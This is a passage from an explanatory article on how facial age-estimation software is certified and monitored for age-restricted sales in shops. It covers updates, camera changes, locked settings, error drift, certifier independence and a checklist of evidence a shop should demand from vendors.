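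Under the scheme's technical rules, a vendor must report a major change within 30 days, and the certifier then decides whether to carry out another audit. The vendor can release a minor change without another audit. A change can count as minor if it leaves the accuracy level the same, and software that went from passing 2 per cent of underage people to passing 4 per cent might still be Highly Effective. The vendor should at least run every new version on the photographs from the original test, which takes little work if the people in them agreed to let the vendor keep their pictures.

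Tests on old photographs cannot show how the software will perform with a new camera, and NIST's webcam results showed that a change of camera can make a large difference. A supermarket that moves certified software from a tablet to a camera built into its tills needs a new test with live people.

A manager who wants shorter queues might lower the challenge age. If it were 21 instead of 25, idemia-002 would pass at least one in ten 17-year-olds. The technical rules require vendors to prevent shops from choosing settings that undermine certified performance, such as a lower threshold or no liveness check. The shop should check on its own tills that these settings are locked, because a lock is much better protection than an instruction in the manual.

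Error rates can drift after deployment even if the software doesn't change, because a lens gets dirty, winter sun shines through a window, or teenagers take up a new style of make-up. The technical rules call for automatic monitoring of error rates "where technically feasible". At a till, this is feasible for only one kind of error. When the software sends an adult to an attendant, the ID check shows her real age. When it approves a sale, no ID is checked, so a wrongly approved sale isn't recorded as an error.

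A shop can still watch for warning signs, such as one till that suddenly sends far fewer customers to staff than the others. It needs test purchases to measure illegal sales, and a small number of them will reveal only large problems. The shop would need test purchases by about 400 different 17-year-olds to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a failure rate had doubled from 2 to 4 per cent.

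### Is independent certification worth having?

The main argument for certification is that almost no shop could test a product itself. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology found that collecting images of children is particularly challenging, and few corner shops could recruit 300 teenagers. One certifier can test a product on behalf of every shop that might buy it. It can also inspect raw data and try to fool the product with masks and photographs, which NIST's age tests leave out. The certifier can also make the vendor agree to the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

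Critics can reasonably object that the certifier has a reason to please the vendors who pay it. The Age Check Certification Scheme replies that it takes no fee from certification and that an independent panel oversees its impartiality. But AVID does get paid, and it has the same Stockport address as the scheme's owner. Tony Allen, AVID's contact on the UKAS schedule, also worked on ISO/IEC 27566, according to StandICT.eu's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*.

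None of this shows that any certificate is wrong. Vendors pay for most product certification, standards committees need people who know the subject, and UKAS assesses AVID from outside. Publishing complete test results would address these concerns better, because buyers could judge the evidence without trusting anyone's independence.

In *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies*, a study for the ICO, the Age Check Certification Scheme's own staff called it inadequate to state only the mean absolute error or, for yes/no checks, only the false positive rate.

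Another criticism is that age estimation is tested too little and not yet well enough. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics, a testing laboratory, said companies are deploying age estimation faster than testing methods and capacity can keep up, according to Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem*. His firm would benefit from more testing, but the government's study also found gaps in the evidence on how the software's limitations affect real users.

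The scheme's general rules state that certification "does not guarantee the performance" of any product, because the scheme monitors products by sampling. A certificate is still good evidence that someone other than the vendor examined the product. It is a sensible minimum for a shop to demand, but the shop also needs figures for 17-year-olds at its own challenge age and on its own tills.

### What a shop should ask for

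- **Legal basis:** written advice that the shop may use an estimate for each product it sells.
- **Certificate:** the full schedule as well as the front page, a matching entry in the public registry, and proof that the certifier's accreditation covers those rules.
- **Version:** the exact software version that the certifier tested, and the version that will run on the tills.
- **Errors at 17:** the share of 17-year-olds who pass at the shop's challenge age. An average error, or a rate for all under-18s, is no substitute.
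- **Sample:** how many different 17-year-olds took part, how many passed, and the 95 per cent upper limit, separately for each sex and ethnic or skin-tone group.
- **Delays:** the share of adults sent to staff at the same setting, and the share of scans that produce no estimate.
- **Conditions:** the camera, distance, height and lighting used in the test, with results from the same model of till. These should include wheelchair users and short customers.
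- **Attacks:** every type of photograph, screen, mask or disguise that the testers tried, with the number of attempts and successes for each.
- **Settings:** who can change the challenge age, the uncertainty limit or the liveness check, and a log of every change.
- **Updates:** notice before each new version, results from the same test as before, and the right to go back to the old version.
- **Own tills:** supervised test purchases before launch, after any major update or change of camera, and at regular intervals.
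- **Digital proof of age:** if the supplier also offers this, its entry on the government register, confirmation of at least medium confidence, and an agreement that covers the premises.
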